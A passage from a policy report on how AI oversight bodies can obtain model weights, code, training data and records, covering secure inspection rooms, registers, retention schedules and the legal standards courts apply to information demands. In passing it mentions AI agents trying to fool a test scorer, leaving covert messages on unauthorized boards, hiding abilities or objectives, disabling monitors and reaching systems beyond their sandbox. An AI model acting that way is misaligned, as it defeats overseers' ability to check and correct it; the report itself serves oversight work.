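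A third-party site would suit cases where several authorities need the same model or where the developer's own systems are under suspicion. Its drawback is that the weights must be moved there. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that keep each side's secrets from the other, may eventually make such testing safer, but Charnock and colleagues think they must first become more efficient and easier to use.

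By default, overseers should inspect weights in place rather than demand a copy. An order to preserve the model deals with most of the risk that the developer will delete or alter it, which is the main argument for handover. The developer can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the weights. Handover becomes reasonable if the developer has already tampered with evidence or repeatedly fails to keep the inspection running. Even then, it may be better to keep the copy at a third-party site, since a government agency would have to guard it against very capable thieves.

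### Source code

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes access to source code, training data, logs and internal documents as "outside-the-box" access, separate from access to the model's internals. The distinction is useful because someone with all of a model's weights may still not know whether a monitoring program was running last June, or how a test's scorer decided that an agent had passed. The code and its dated history of changes can answer both questions. At OpenAI, the scorer's code would have shown whether the check that the agents tried to fool had ever existed.

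An oversight body rarely needs everything, so it can ask for the relevant component, the configuration files in force on the dates in question and an engineer to explain them. Its staff can read the code on the developer's machines. In the *Times* case, the court allowed the newspaper to examine ChatGPT's source code only under secure conditions, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Running the code is harder than reading it, because it may depend on many of the developer's other systems. If inspectors need the code run, they should watch the developer's staff run it.

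### Training data in a locked room

Outsiders first saw OpenAI's training data because of a copyright suit. In 2024, authors including Sarah Silverman reached an agreement that let their representatives view it on a locked-down computer in a secure room in San Francisco, as Futurism reports. The news publishers obtained similar access that October, under terms that Judge Wang approved in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). The main terms were:

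- OpenAI provided a secured laptop that could reach the computer holding the data but no unauthorized machines, with a directory of the data in advance.
- The publishers gave five days' notice of each inspection. The room was open during business hours, but automated searches could run around the clock by arrangement.
- They could add their own search software if they supplied it seven days ahead and OpenAI approved it. OpenAI could not withhold approval unreasonably.
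- They could not bring in phones, cameras or drives. They could note statistics such as the number of matches, but could not copy the data into their notes.
- To take an excerpt away, they saved it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI had seven business days to supply the excerpt or object.
- OpenAI could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.

In March 2025, the same court's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) applied almost identical terms to post-training data held by Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant.

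The News Plaintiffs say they experienced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week alone, although the protocol looks workable as written. They also say OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had provided and shut down searches that were still running.

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines set aside for them. The company recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names. According to a letter quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence*, this meant the recovered files could no longer show where OpenAI had used the publishers' articles to build its models. The publishers' lawyers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was deliberate, as MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* also reports, but they had to start the work again. They then spent another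 three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf.

In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyer told the court that the company did not have tools to search the training data efficiently. The publishers now allege that it had already searched for their content as part of Project Giraffe. If so, the secure room may have been unnecessary. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the *Daily News*, accused the company of two years of "making misrepresentations" about its ability to search. OpenAI disputes the publishers' account. Still, an oversight body can guard against this problem with little effort. Before anyone sets up a secure room, it should make a company officer state under oath which search tools and past search results exist.

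An oversight body could reuse most of the protocol, but some terms suit a lawsuit better than an investigation. A developer that approves each piece of software and prints each excerpt can work out what the inspectors are looking for. A neutral technician could check the software for security instead, and the inspectors could keep their excerpts under seal. They also need a backup of their work that the developer's engineers can't reach, and a rule that nobody restarts or wipes a machine without their consent. The developer should have to give them an extra day for every day they lose.

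Courts sometimes order a copy of training data. Debevoise reports that in the authors' suit against OpenAI, a court required the company to produce the complete English Colang dataset and told the parties to agree on a new security protocol to protect it. The authors could then search the data without depending on OpenAI's machines. Requiring a developer to hand over one named dataset is much easier to justify than requiring it to hand over everything a model learned from, which would give the recipient vast amounts of other people's copyrighted and personal material.

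### When an index would do

An oversight body can answer many questions about training data without reading it. Provenance records are enough to establish where the data came from and how the developer meant to filter it. A searchable index finds every occurrence of a phrase and returns the number of matches and their locations, without showing the inspector the rest of the data. An index could have answered much of the publishers' question about whether their articles were in the training data.

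Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of disclosure for training data. At the lowest level, developers disclose information such as which websites they excluded and which dual-use topics, those with both harmless and dangerous applications, the data includes. The middle level adds the proportion of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. At the highest level, evaluators see a detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it, and can make controlled queries, but they don't receive a full copy.

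Searching an index for exact phrases misses paraphrases and translations, and the index covers only what the developer loads into it. If the developer indexes all the text it collected, rather than just the training mix, searches will also match text the model wasn't trained on. Inspectors should test the index with passages they know were in the training data. They should also read a random sample of documents in place and compare it with the provenance records.

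Overseers need the data itself when nobody knows what to search for, or when they want to know how the data changed the model. An overseer who suspects that a developer's examples taught a model to conceal its mistakes has to read those examples. They will usually be in the post-training data, which is much smaller than the pre-training data, so a small team could realistically read a good sample of it.

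### Matching the access to the question

The table gives the least intrusive access likely to settle some common questions. An oversight body should demand more only if the first answer is inconclusive, or if it has reason to think the developer has interfered with the test.

| Oversight question | Least intrusive access likely to be enough | Form of access |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups of people differently? | Outputs, with thousands of queries | Remote |
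| Can users still get the released product to do something dangerous? | Outputs from the product as customers use it | Remote |
| How likely is one specific harmful reply? | Output probabilities | Remote |
| Does the model have an ability that it refuses to show? | Outputs from a version without refusal training, then fine-tuning | Remote, on the developer's servers |
| Did the developer swap the model's responses during an audit? | Internal activations for a sample of queries | In-place inspection |
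| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Outputs through an interface that allows raw text and half-written replies, then weights and post-training data | Remote, then in-place inspection |
| Would a model that the developer has withdrawn repeat what it did? | A supervised run in a reconstruction of the original environment | In-place inspection |
| Was a safeguard running on a given date? | The relevant code, configuration files and history of changes | In-place inspection |
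| Did the developer train on a particular website or text? | Provenance records, then a searchable index | Written answer, then controlled queries |
| Did the filters remove hazardous material? | A searchable index, the filter's code and a random sample of documents | In-place inspection |
| Could the developer alter or delete the model during the investigation? | A preservation order and a fingerprint of the weights, then a sealed copy if the developer has already tampered with evidence | Third-party site for the copy |

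## Registers and retention duties

An oversight body can't demand a model it doesn't know exists, or a log that the developer has deleted. Registers and inventories show the body what exists, and retention duties require developers to keep records available until it requests them.

### The circularity problem

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem that regulators face when a company uses a model only internally. Normally an authority must establish that a law covers an activity before it can compel disclosure. But whether an AI law covers an internal model tends to depend on how much computing went into training it, what it can do and what the company uses it for, which are facts the authority would need to compel the company to disclose. When a company sells a model, users, researchers and journalists supply some of these facts,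 but nobody outside the company sees a model used only internally.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill that would let the Department of Energy request weights, has this problem because the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying untested models doesn't help, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could breach the duty to take part by using a powerful model internally for years, undetected.

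They are more optimistic about the EU's AI Act. Under one of its recitals, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They think this covers most models that companies use for their own work. Even if they are right, the Commission would need to show that the company had given the model tools and put it to work, and the Commission would have to get that information from the company.

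Regulators have more trouble knowing which models to ask about than which companies to ask. The companies that train the largest models are publicly known, and the FTC can send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant material, whether or not an AI law covers them. But before the attack on Hugging Face, a regulator would have had little reason to ask OpenAI about the internal research model behind it.

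### Registration by training compute

New York's RAISE Act partly solves this. As Kwon and Casper described it in January 2026, large developers must file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. California has no equivalent. The New York register identifies the developers but not the models they use internally.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a register of AI models. Each entry would give the model's size, the computing used to train it, the amount and origin of its training data, its security and its test results. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and a company that failed to register would pay a percentage of its annual turnover. Businesses would have to confirm that any model they used was on the register.

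The proposal would have developers register a model only before releasing it to the public. This leaves a large gap, because a model with no outside customers would never be registered, and there would be no customers to notice that it was missing. The EU's chemicals register, which McKernon and colleagues cite as a precedent, has a better trigger. Companies must register a substance once they make or import more than a tonne of it in a year. The equivalent for AI would be registration before a training run above a set size.

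Large training runs are hard to hide. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need roughly a hundred times as much computing, or about 100,000 processors like those used for Olmo 3 running for nearly two months. An oversight body could therefore check the register against reports from cloud companies, though a developer with its own data centers would be harder to check.

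Registering a few large runs a year is a small burden. But a developer can avoid registering by staying just below the computing threshold, or by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Kwon and Casper suggest also counting the computing used to run a model, which would catch a small model that a company used heavily. They accept that any such number may be a poor guide to risk.

### An inventory of internal models

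One registered model can have dozens of derived versions. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request, and may give them access to private code or let them start training runs. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full entries for only the most capable. This would reduce paperwork, but a slightly less capable version with no safeguards could go without a full entry.

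A developer should therefore keep an inventory of every model in internal use. Each entry should list the version and its parent, the date it went into use, the tools and permissions it has, the safeguards removed, and the person responsible. The inventory should also record where the weights are, including those of withdrawn models.

The most obvious way for a developer to keep a model out of an inventory is to call it an experiment. California and New York both require developers to assess risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively". They suggest asking instead whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Those questions are better, but the company would still be assessing itself. The software that assigns processors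 to models could automatically add a model to the inventory once it had run for a set number of hours.

A company can also get around a reporting duty by changing a model gradually. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change looked important enough to report. The company should have to compare each new version with the last one it assessed, rather than with the version just before it.

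A complete inventory would also help a thief choose what to steal. The developer could keep the full version on its own systems, where officials can inspect it, and file only a short list of its models with each one's size and purpose.

### When the company decides what to report

Besides an inventory of what exists, an overseer needs to be told when something goes wrong. Kwon and Casper suggest that certain events should trigger a fresh assessment of a model, such as the model showing sophisticated deception in a test, or a company deciding to use it for a new high-stakes task. They warn that companies could train models to pass the tests, and that the triggers would be hard to keep up to date. The same events could trigger a report to the overseer, but someone has to decide whether such an event has happened. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must already update their reports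 when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developers decide what counts as material.

A reporting duty can fail badly when it depends on the company's own judgment. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a substance poses a substantial risk, so the agency hears nothing until the company reaches that conclusion.

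DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon products. In 1981 it obtained evidence from pregnant workers and their babies that PFOA crosses the placenta. By 1987 it understood that PFOA levels in tap water in homes near its West Virginia plant exceeded the company's own guideline. The EPA learned of both in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont documents by suing the company, according to a memo by the EPA's head of enforcement (Nakayama, 2005, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*).

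A direct request had already failed. In May 1997 the EPA used the plant's waste permit to ask DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont's reply a month later left out the 1981 results. The EPA evidently had no list of DuPont's studies to check the reply against, and it confirmed the omission only in early 2004.

DuPont was prepared to argue that the human data merely confirmed similar animal results it had already submitted. *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) reports that the company admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA. DuPont's argument seems weak, since the EPA had no other human evidence, but a reporting duty that depends on the company's judgment encourages such arguments.

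The EPA had also made its own rules confusing. Starting in 1991, it offered companies a program for auditing and settling past failures to report. Its many statements about the program left the judge with "great difficulty making sense" of the terms. Nakayama feared that the EPA might recover nothing for the water results.

In theory, DuPont could have been fined up to $183.8 million for failing to report the 1981 finding alone, which it withheld for 7,204 days. In 2005 it settled all eight counts for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had obtained under any federal environmental statute, but it came to less than $1,500 for each day that DuPont had failed to report the 1981 finding. The EPA settled for so little partly because a judge might have applied a five-year limit on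 penalties, so DuPont probably benefited from having withheld the finding for so long.

Enforcement had some effect on other companies. Nakayama says reports to the EPA increased significantly after the agency filed its first complaint in 2004, but gives no figures.

AI developers should have to report certain events regardless of how serious they think the events are. The list could include a model reaching a system outside its test environment, disabling a monitor, or failing a test in the company's own safety framework. For other risks that staff raise, the company should record any decision not to report, with the reasons and the name of whoever made it. An investigator could then demand all of these records together. The oversight body would receive many trivial notices, so it should keep the form short and ask for details only when it wants them. A company could still avoid the duty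 by running fewer tests, so Arnold and Llerena's proposed minimum for risk assessments is also needed.

### Protected channels for employees

Bilott got DuPont's documents through a lawsuit, but an internal AI incident may have no outside victim who could sue. Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of information about internal violations.

California requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and to send them monthly updates on any investigation. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a software store and notices agents leaving messages in it might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's law.

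Even a protected employee has to recognize the problem, know that a regulator would care, and risk their career. Some OpenAI employees alleged that executives pressed staff to keep quiet about the German wiki. Whether or not they did, an internal reporting channel is of limited use to someone whose complaint is about the people who run it.

Employees should be able to go directly to the oversight body, and whistleblower protection should cover contractors and all technical staff. They don't need to take any files. If an employee says which system holds a log and roughly when the incident happened, officials can demand the log, and the company's secrets stay inside the company until then. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so officials should treat them as reasons to investigate rather than as evidence. A company can also avoid tips by limiting how many people know about a project, so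 employee reports can't replace an inventory.

### Google's disappearing chats

A tip about a conversation is much less useful if the conversation has been deleted. Google's internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours unless a user turned on the history setting. If someone turned it on partway through a conversation, the system kept only the messages sent after that.

In a February 2023 brief, the Justice Department (2023) argued that Google should have stopped deleting messages in mid-2019, when it could reasonably expect the government to sue over its search business. On that view, Google had spent more than three and a half years destroying messages it had a duty to keep.

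Three federal judges dealt with the deleted chats. James Donato heard Epic Games' lawsuit over Google's app store. Testimony in that case showed that employees up to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had deliberately used the setting to delete conversations. Donato called this "a frontal assault on the fair administration of justice" and promised to investigate, according to GigaLaw's *Judge Vows to Investigate Google for Deleting Evidence* (2023). He told the jurors that they could, but need not, infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found for Epic.

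The other two judges imposed no penalty for the chats when they ruled on Google's liability. In the search case, Amit Mehta said that the failure to keep chats might warrant sanctions. In the government's advertising case, Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's "systematic disregard" of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable", as quoted in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. Both judges found Google liable on the evidence that survived, so they didn't need to decide what the missing messages would have shown. In September 2026 Brinkema let Google keep its advertising exchange but ordered changes to how it operates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge allows Google to avoid breakup in win against DOJ*.

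These rulings would be of little help to an AI overseer. The government had plenty of other evidence about Google's business, whereas an investigator of a near miss at an AI developer may have only a few messages from one night. Donato's remedy requires a jury, and it came years after the messages had disappeared. Courts also have to decide when a company should have expected a lawsuit. A retention duty avoids that dispute because it applies from the moment someone creates the record.

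Retention rules should also not leave individual employees to decide which messages to keep. The company should set its systems to keep the messages of everyone involved in safety decisions, and ban disappearing messages for that work. People will still discuss some things in person without leaving a record. The law can partly make up for this by requiring a signed record of the decision, including any objections, before a company releases a model or restarts a test after a security alert.

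### A draft retention schedule

The schedule below is for an imaginary frontier developer. Each retention period starts when the record is created, and a hold suspends deletion until the oversight body lifts it. The storage column shows how much data the developer would be storing once each period had run in full.

| Record | Period | Trigger for a hold | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inventory, safety sign-offs and decisions not to report | 20 years | Any investigation of the developer | Under 1 TB |
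| Messages and notes of people who make safety decisions | 3 years | An incident, or a recorded objection to a decision | 15 TB |
| Evaluation results and transcripts | 5 years | A demand or complaint about the model tested | 200 TB |
| Transcripts of internal agents | 1 year | An alert about unauthorized access or disabled monitoring | 1,460 TB |
| Access logs for weights, and monitoring alerts | 3 years | Suspected theft or escape | 55 TB |
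| Code, configuration files and their history | 10 years | An investigation of a model that used them | 10 TB |
| Post-training data, and provenance records for all data | 5 years | A question about how a behavior arose | 50 TB |
| Pretraining text | 3 years | A dispute about what the developer collected | 1,200 TB |
| Weights of each version released or used internally | 5 years | Any incident involving that version | 1,200 TB |
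| Training snapshots | 1 year | An incident involving a model from that run | 1,680 TB |
| Random sample of customer conversations, with identifying details removed | 1 year | A complaint about the product's behavior | About 1 TB |

The estimates depend on these assumptions, which are illustrative and don't describe any actual company:

- The largest models have 3 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each in use and 14 in a training snapshot.
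- The developer carries out four large training runs a year and keeps ten snapshots from each. It releases or starts using 40 full-size versions a year.
- It collects 100 trillion tokens of text a year, at 4 bytes a token, plus 10 terabytes of post-training data and provenance records.
- It runs 10 million evaluations a year, averaging a million tokens each, and its internal agents add a trillion tokens of transcript a day.
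- Five hundred people make safety decisions, and each produces 10 gigabytes of messages and documents a year.
- The systems record 100 million access events and alerts a day, at 500 bytes each. Code takes up a terabyte a year.
- The customer sample is 5 million conversations a month, at 20 kilobytes each.

The total is about 5,900 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost about $1.4 million a year, or twice that with a backup. If the agents wrote ten times as much, the bill without a backup would be about $4.6 million. Images, video and the staff needed to run the system would add to the cost.

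The decision records have the longest retention period because they take up little space and because DuPont's 1981 finding took almost 20 years to reach the EPA. Keeping agents' transcripts for one year would have been long enough for the events at OpenAI, where the unauthorized message boards dated from May 2026 and the FTC sent its demand in October. The customer sample is small to protect privacy, but even a small sample may conflict with promises to delete users' conversations. It might still be less intrusive than the emergency order that made OpenAI save nearly all of ChatGPT's output.

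A hold on deleting records should start automatically when an alert fires, an outsider reports a break-in or the oversight body sends a letter, so that nobody has to decide whether a lawsuit is likely. It should cover the affected systems' records from, say, 30 days before the event onward, and the company's software should apply it without relying on staff to change their settings.

Old weights are the most dangerous item on the list, because a thief could use them as well as new ones. The developer should encrypt them and keep them offline. If the schedule proves too expensive, the developer should stop keeping the training snapshots first. Investigators could then no longer see when in training a behavior appeared, but they could still test the finished model.

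## Writing a demand that courts uphold

Even when a developer has kept a record, its lawyers can ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand for it. Judges in the United States and the EU usually side with the regulator. American judges mainly ask whether the records might be relevant to something the agency may investigate, while European judges look more closely at how well the regulator explained its reasons. An oversight body's demand should be fairly safe under either system if it meets the stricter standard on each point, which takes an extra page or two of drafting.

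### State the suspicion

American agencies need very little reason to demand information. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had won an order against certain pricing practices in the salt industry, and the producers had reported that they were obeying it. Four years later, the FTC demanded detailed reports to check that they still were, though it had no evidence that they weren't. Two companies refused, calling the demand a "fishing expedition". The Court upheld the demand even on the assumption that they were right. It compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects that the law is being violated, or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not".

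An agency doesn't have to prove that the law applies to the recipient before a court will enforce its demand. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers argued that a federal wage and hour law didn't cover them, and that a court should settle this before enforcing the government's subpoenas. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the subpoenas could be enforced first, because finding out whether the law covered the publishers was part of the investigation.

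This ruling largely solves the circular problem with internal models, at least in the United States. An agency could demand records of how much computing went into a model and what the company uses it for, then decide whether the law covers the model. But the Court relied on a statute that explicitly gave officials the power to investigate possible violations. A legislature writing an AI law should include the same power and state that officials can use it to find out whether the law applies.

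In the EU, the regulator has to say what it suspects. The European Commission lost on this point at the Court of Justice of the European Union in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). The Commission believed that cement makers were running a cartel. It inspected companies' premises in 2008 and 2009 and sent HeidelbergCement three requests for information. In March 2011 it sent a binding 94-page questionnaire covering transactions in twelve countries over ten years.

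The Commission justified all this in a few vague sentences that mentioned import restrictions, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices relating thereto" in the markets for cement and related products. The earlier decision to open the proceedings was no clearer. It listed the products only as examples and named ten countries, while the questionnaire covered twelve.

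The Court annulled the demand five years after the Commission had sent it. The Commission had to make its suspicions clear so that the company and a judge could tell which of the questions were necessary. It didn't have to reveal its evidence or set out a precise legal case. The Court might have accepted vaguer reasons at the start of an investigation, but by 2011 the Commission had been investigating for more than two years and knew enough to be specific.

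Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) interprets the rulings as requiring a fuller explanation for a more burdensome request. An oversight body can therefore send a short demand with a short explanation in the week after an incident. If it sends a much longer demand six months later, it should rewrite the explanation to reflect what it has learned.

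The Commission did better in *Lagardère SA v European Commission* (2026), a ruling by the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. Vivendi, a French media group, had agreed to buy its rival Lagardère, and the Commission suspected Vivendi of taking control before it had permission. In September 2023 the Commission demanded documents from both companies. It listed the decisions in which it thought Vivendi might have interfered, including a radio station's program schedule, the departures of journalists, and Lagardère's failure to bid for the publisher Simon & Schuster.

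Lagardère complained that the Commission hadn't justified its choice of people or dates. The court found the reasons obvious from the context. The people had held strategic roles, and the period began two months before Vivendi first bought shares in Lagardère. According to Mondaq's *Procedural themes in EU merger enforcement*, the regulator must explain the purpose of its investigation but needn't defend every search term, person and date.

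These cases concern competition law, and no court has yet applied them to a demand under the AI Act. They will probably apply there too. The European Commission's published text of Article 91 describes what a request must contain in almost the same words as the competition rules, and the General Court readily extended HeidelbergCement from the rules on cartels to the rules on mergers. A request to an AI developer that cited only "concerns about safety" would be vulnerable to challenge, especially if it was the third or fourth sent to that developer.

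### Ask only for records that bear on it

*Morton Salt* also sets out the test that American courts usually apply to a demand's scope. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be "too indefinite", and the information sought must be reasonably relevant. *Oklahoma Press* similarly requires the description of the documents to be adequate for the inquiry but not excessive.

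Breadth alone is a weak objection to a demand. In *Adams v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1961), the Eighth Circuit reversed part of a lower court's refusal to enforce sections of a subpoena it considered too broad, because the material was relevant to the suspected conspiracy. A recipient can also object that the burden is too great, but in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court in Washington said that compliance would have to threaten to disrupt or seriously hinder the company's normal operations. A large AI developer would struggle to show this for the logs of one test, though it might succeed if an agency asked for every transcript the developer's AI agents had ever produced.

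*United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, adds two conditions. The Internal Revenue Service had to show a legitimate purpose and possible relevance, and also that it didn't already have the information and had followed its own procedures. An oversight body should check what the developer has already volunteered and leave it out of the demand. This check is easy to forget when one team receives incident reports and another drafts demands.

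In *Morton Salt*, one of the salt companies warned that if the FTC won, it could order carmakers to file reports that included actual cars. The Court replied that the power to demand reports would stop well short of that. An AI developer could similarly argue that an order for a special report cannot require it to attach the model's weights. An agency that wants the model should use a power that expressly covers models, if it has one.

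EU courts also tolerate heavy demands when the regulator can connect them to its suspicions. The Commission formally accused Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, of predatory pricing, heard its defense, and then sent it a long set of questions that were costly to answer. Qualcomm argued that the Commission was making it do the investigators' work, but it lost in the General Court in 2019 and in the Court of Justice in 2021. The Commission could explain why it still needed the information, because some of the questions arose from Qualcomm's defense. The General Court also held in its 2019 ruling that a company under investigation has a duty to cooperate actively, and it repeated this in Lagardère's case.

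Search terms make relevance harder to judge, because nobody knows which documents they will match until someone runs them. In 2020 the Commission ordered Meta to hand over every document that matched its search terms and was held by certain senior staff. The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023) reports that the terms included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and that Meta faced a fine of up to €8 million a day. Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*.

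Meta lost in the General Court in May 2023 and appealed. *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn 'aberrant' info demands* (Crofts, 2025) reports that at a hearing in November 2025, Meta accused the Commission of "draining an ocean to catch a fish". Meta made a better argument in its written grounds of appeal, on EUR-Lex. During an inspection, officials generally have to sift through documents and copy only the relevant ones, but with a search-term demand they receive everything that matches. Meta therefore wanted equivalent filters for search-term demands.

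Athanasios Rantos, the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice on the case, rejected the argument in February 2026. *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarizes his view that judges can't assess necessity by counting irrelevant documents, and that requests for information have adequate safeguards of their own. His opinion doesn't bind the Court, and the appeal appears to be pending. If Meta wins, regulators may have to let companies filter the results first.

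An AI overseer can avoid much of this dispute by testing its search terms. Engineers routinely use "kill", "escape" and "sandbox" when writing about ordinary software, so searching for the name of the test environment or the number of a security alert would return far fewer irrelevant messages. Search terms don't suit the agents' own transcripts, so the overseer should specify those by system and date.

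### Keep private material apart

A search of employees' messages will catch medical news and family arguments. An interim ruling in October 2020 led the Commission to let Meta put documents in a virtual data room if they contained sensitive personal data and were unrelated to its business. A few officials would then read them with Meta's lawyers present, and only relevant documents would go into the case file. Rantos accepted that documents mixing business and personal matters can go to the Commission in the normal way.

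In Lagardère's case, the Commission had asked for messages on any personal account or device that one of the named people had used for work at least once, including WhatsApp and Signal messages. The General Court called this a serious interference with private life but upheld the demand, partly because the Commission had limited it to certain people, a specific period and defined search criteria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Competition* (2026). The court also thought that companies could otherwise defeat an investigation by keeping work messages on personal phones.

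In *Personal devices, WhatsApp and Signal within reach*, White & Case expects the judgments to matter for other Commission investigations, such as those into online platforms. But Vivendi (2026) has said it will appeal, so the point isn't settled.

A demand should include safeguards from the start. The Commission didn't explain its protections for journalists' sources until December 2023, after Lagardère had gone to court. It eventually let staff with press cards black out their sources, or withdraw a document if blacking them out was impossible, as long as the company listed what was missing.

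An incident at an AI developer can raise privacy problems for people outside the company. If the developer's agents broke into a hospital's server, their transcripts might contain patients' records. The developer could put those passages in a data room and hand over the rest of the transcripts without delay.

### Ask for facts rather than confessions

The EU gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a French chemicals company objected to questions in a cartel investigation. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents, even if they helped to prove the company's guilt. But the Commission could not compel answers that amounted to admitting an infringement, because it had the burden of proving one.

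The line depends largely on wording. "Why did your managers ignore the warning?" assumes that there was a warning and that managers ignored it. The company's lawyers would probably reply with a paragraph denying that anyone had ignored anything. "List each person who opened the alert, when they opened it and what they did next" asks for facts, and is also likely to get a more useful answer.

American companies have no such protection. *Oklahoma Press* treats it as settled that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination does not let a corporation, or an officer holding its records, refuse to produce them. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) applied this rule to the president and sole shareholder of his companies. He had to hand over their records even though doing so might incriminate him, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had produced them.

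Despite this rule, an engineer can still refuse to testify if a truthful answer might incriminate them, and might resist handing over a purely personal diary. A demand addressed to the company should therefore ask for records of its business, wherever its employees keep them.

### Leave time for a judge

Courts can strike down a demand that is reasonable in scope if the recipient had no chance to contest it. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because hotels could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment. The Court did not question the duty to keep the registers, and it suggested that an officer who feared tampering could guard a register until a hearing.

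The FTC's civil investigative demand avoids this problem because only a court can punish refusal. A new AI law that imposed automatic daily fines would need to allow some chance of review first. *Morton Salt* did not decide what courts should do if an agency let penalties pile up while avoiding a ruling on whether its order was lawful, but the Court clearly disliked the idea.

The same opinion puts a burden on the recipient. The salt companies had refused outright without asking the FTC to narrow anything, so the Court would not consider their complaints about cost. The General Court similarly requires a company that claims it can't comply to show that compliance is absolutely impossible, and the company can't simply report internal difficulties without suggesting another way to comply. Every demand should therefore tell the recipient how and by what date to object, and require it to propose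 an alternative for anything it can't do.

Courts can review a demand quickly. On 28 November 2023, Lagardère asked the General Court to suspend the demand, and it got a temporary suspension the next day. But the whole dispute was slow. The Commission's deadline moved from 27 October 2023 to December and then to February 2024. Lagardère handed over some documents in January 2024, the courts suspended the rest of the demand that June, and the judgment came two years later.

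The investigation could continue after such a delay because the judges kept ordering the company to preserve the disputed documents. An AI overseer should put preservation in a separate part of the demand, so it still applies if a judge suspends the rest. Preserving logs costs little and reveals nothing, so the developer has few good grounds to object.

### Negotiating the scope

Regulators often ask for too much at first and then bargain. American merger reviews are the most developed example. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If the FTC or the Justice Department has serious doubts, it sends a second request for documents and data, and the companies generally can't complete the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied. The two sides spend much of the time before compliance negotiating a narrower request.

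They usually start with custodians, the people whose files the company will search. In 2006 the FTC said it would normally limit these to 35 employees for companies that met certain conditions. In 2018 the Justice Department offered a limit of 20 to companies that agreed to its timetable.

The number of custodians matters so much because it multiplies the number of messages to be searched. If each employee sends or receives 100 messages a working day, searching 3,000 employees for a year of 250 working days covers 75 million messages. Searching 12 people for two weeks covers 12,000, which six reviewers could read in a week at 50 messages an hour. The agency should see an organization chart before it agrees to any names. It can also define custodians by role. The Commission named 15 people in its demand to Lagardère and required the company to identify anyone who had held the same posts before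 or after them.

Date ranges work best when they start from an event. The company should report how many documents each search term matches before either side argues about the term. If a term matches 400,000 messages, the two sides can read a random sample of 500. If only two are relevant, the agency should probably look for a better term, but it should check that the new term still finds those two before switching to it.

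Rolling deadlines let a company deliver records in batches, the most urgent first. In its demand to HeidelbergCement, the Commission allowed two weeks for questions about contacts and meetings and twelve weeks for the rest. The Court annulled the demand because the Commission's stated reasons were vague, and it did not rule on the deadlines, but staggering them was sensible. Staff can read the first batch while the company prepares the second, and may find they no longer need all of the second.

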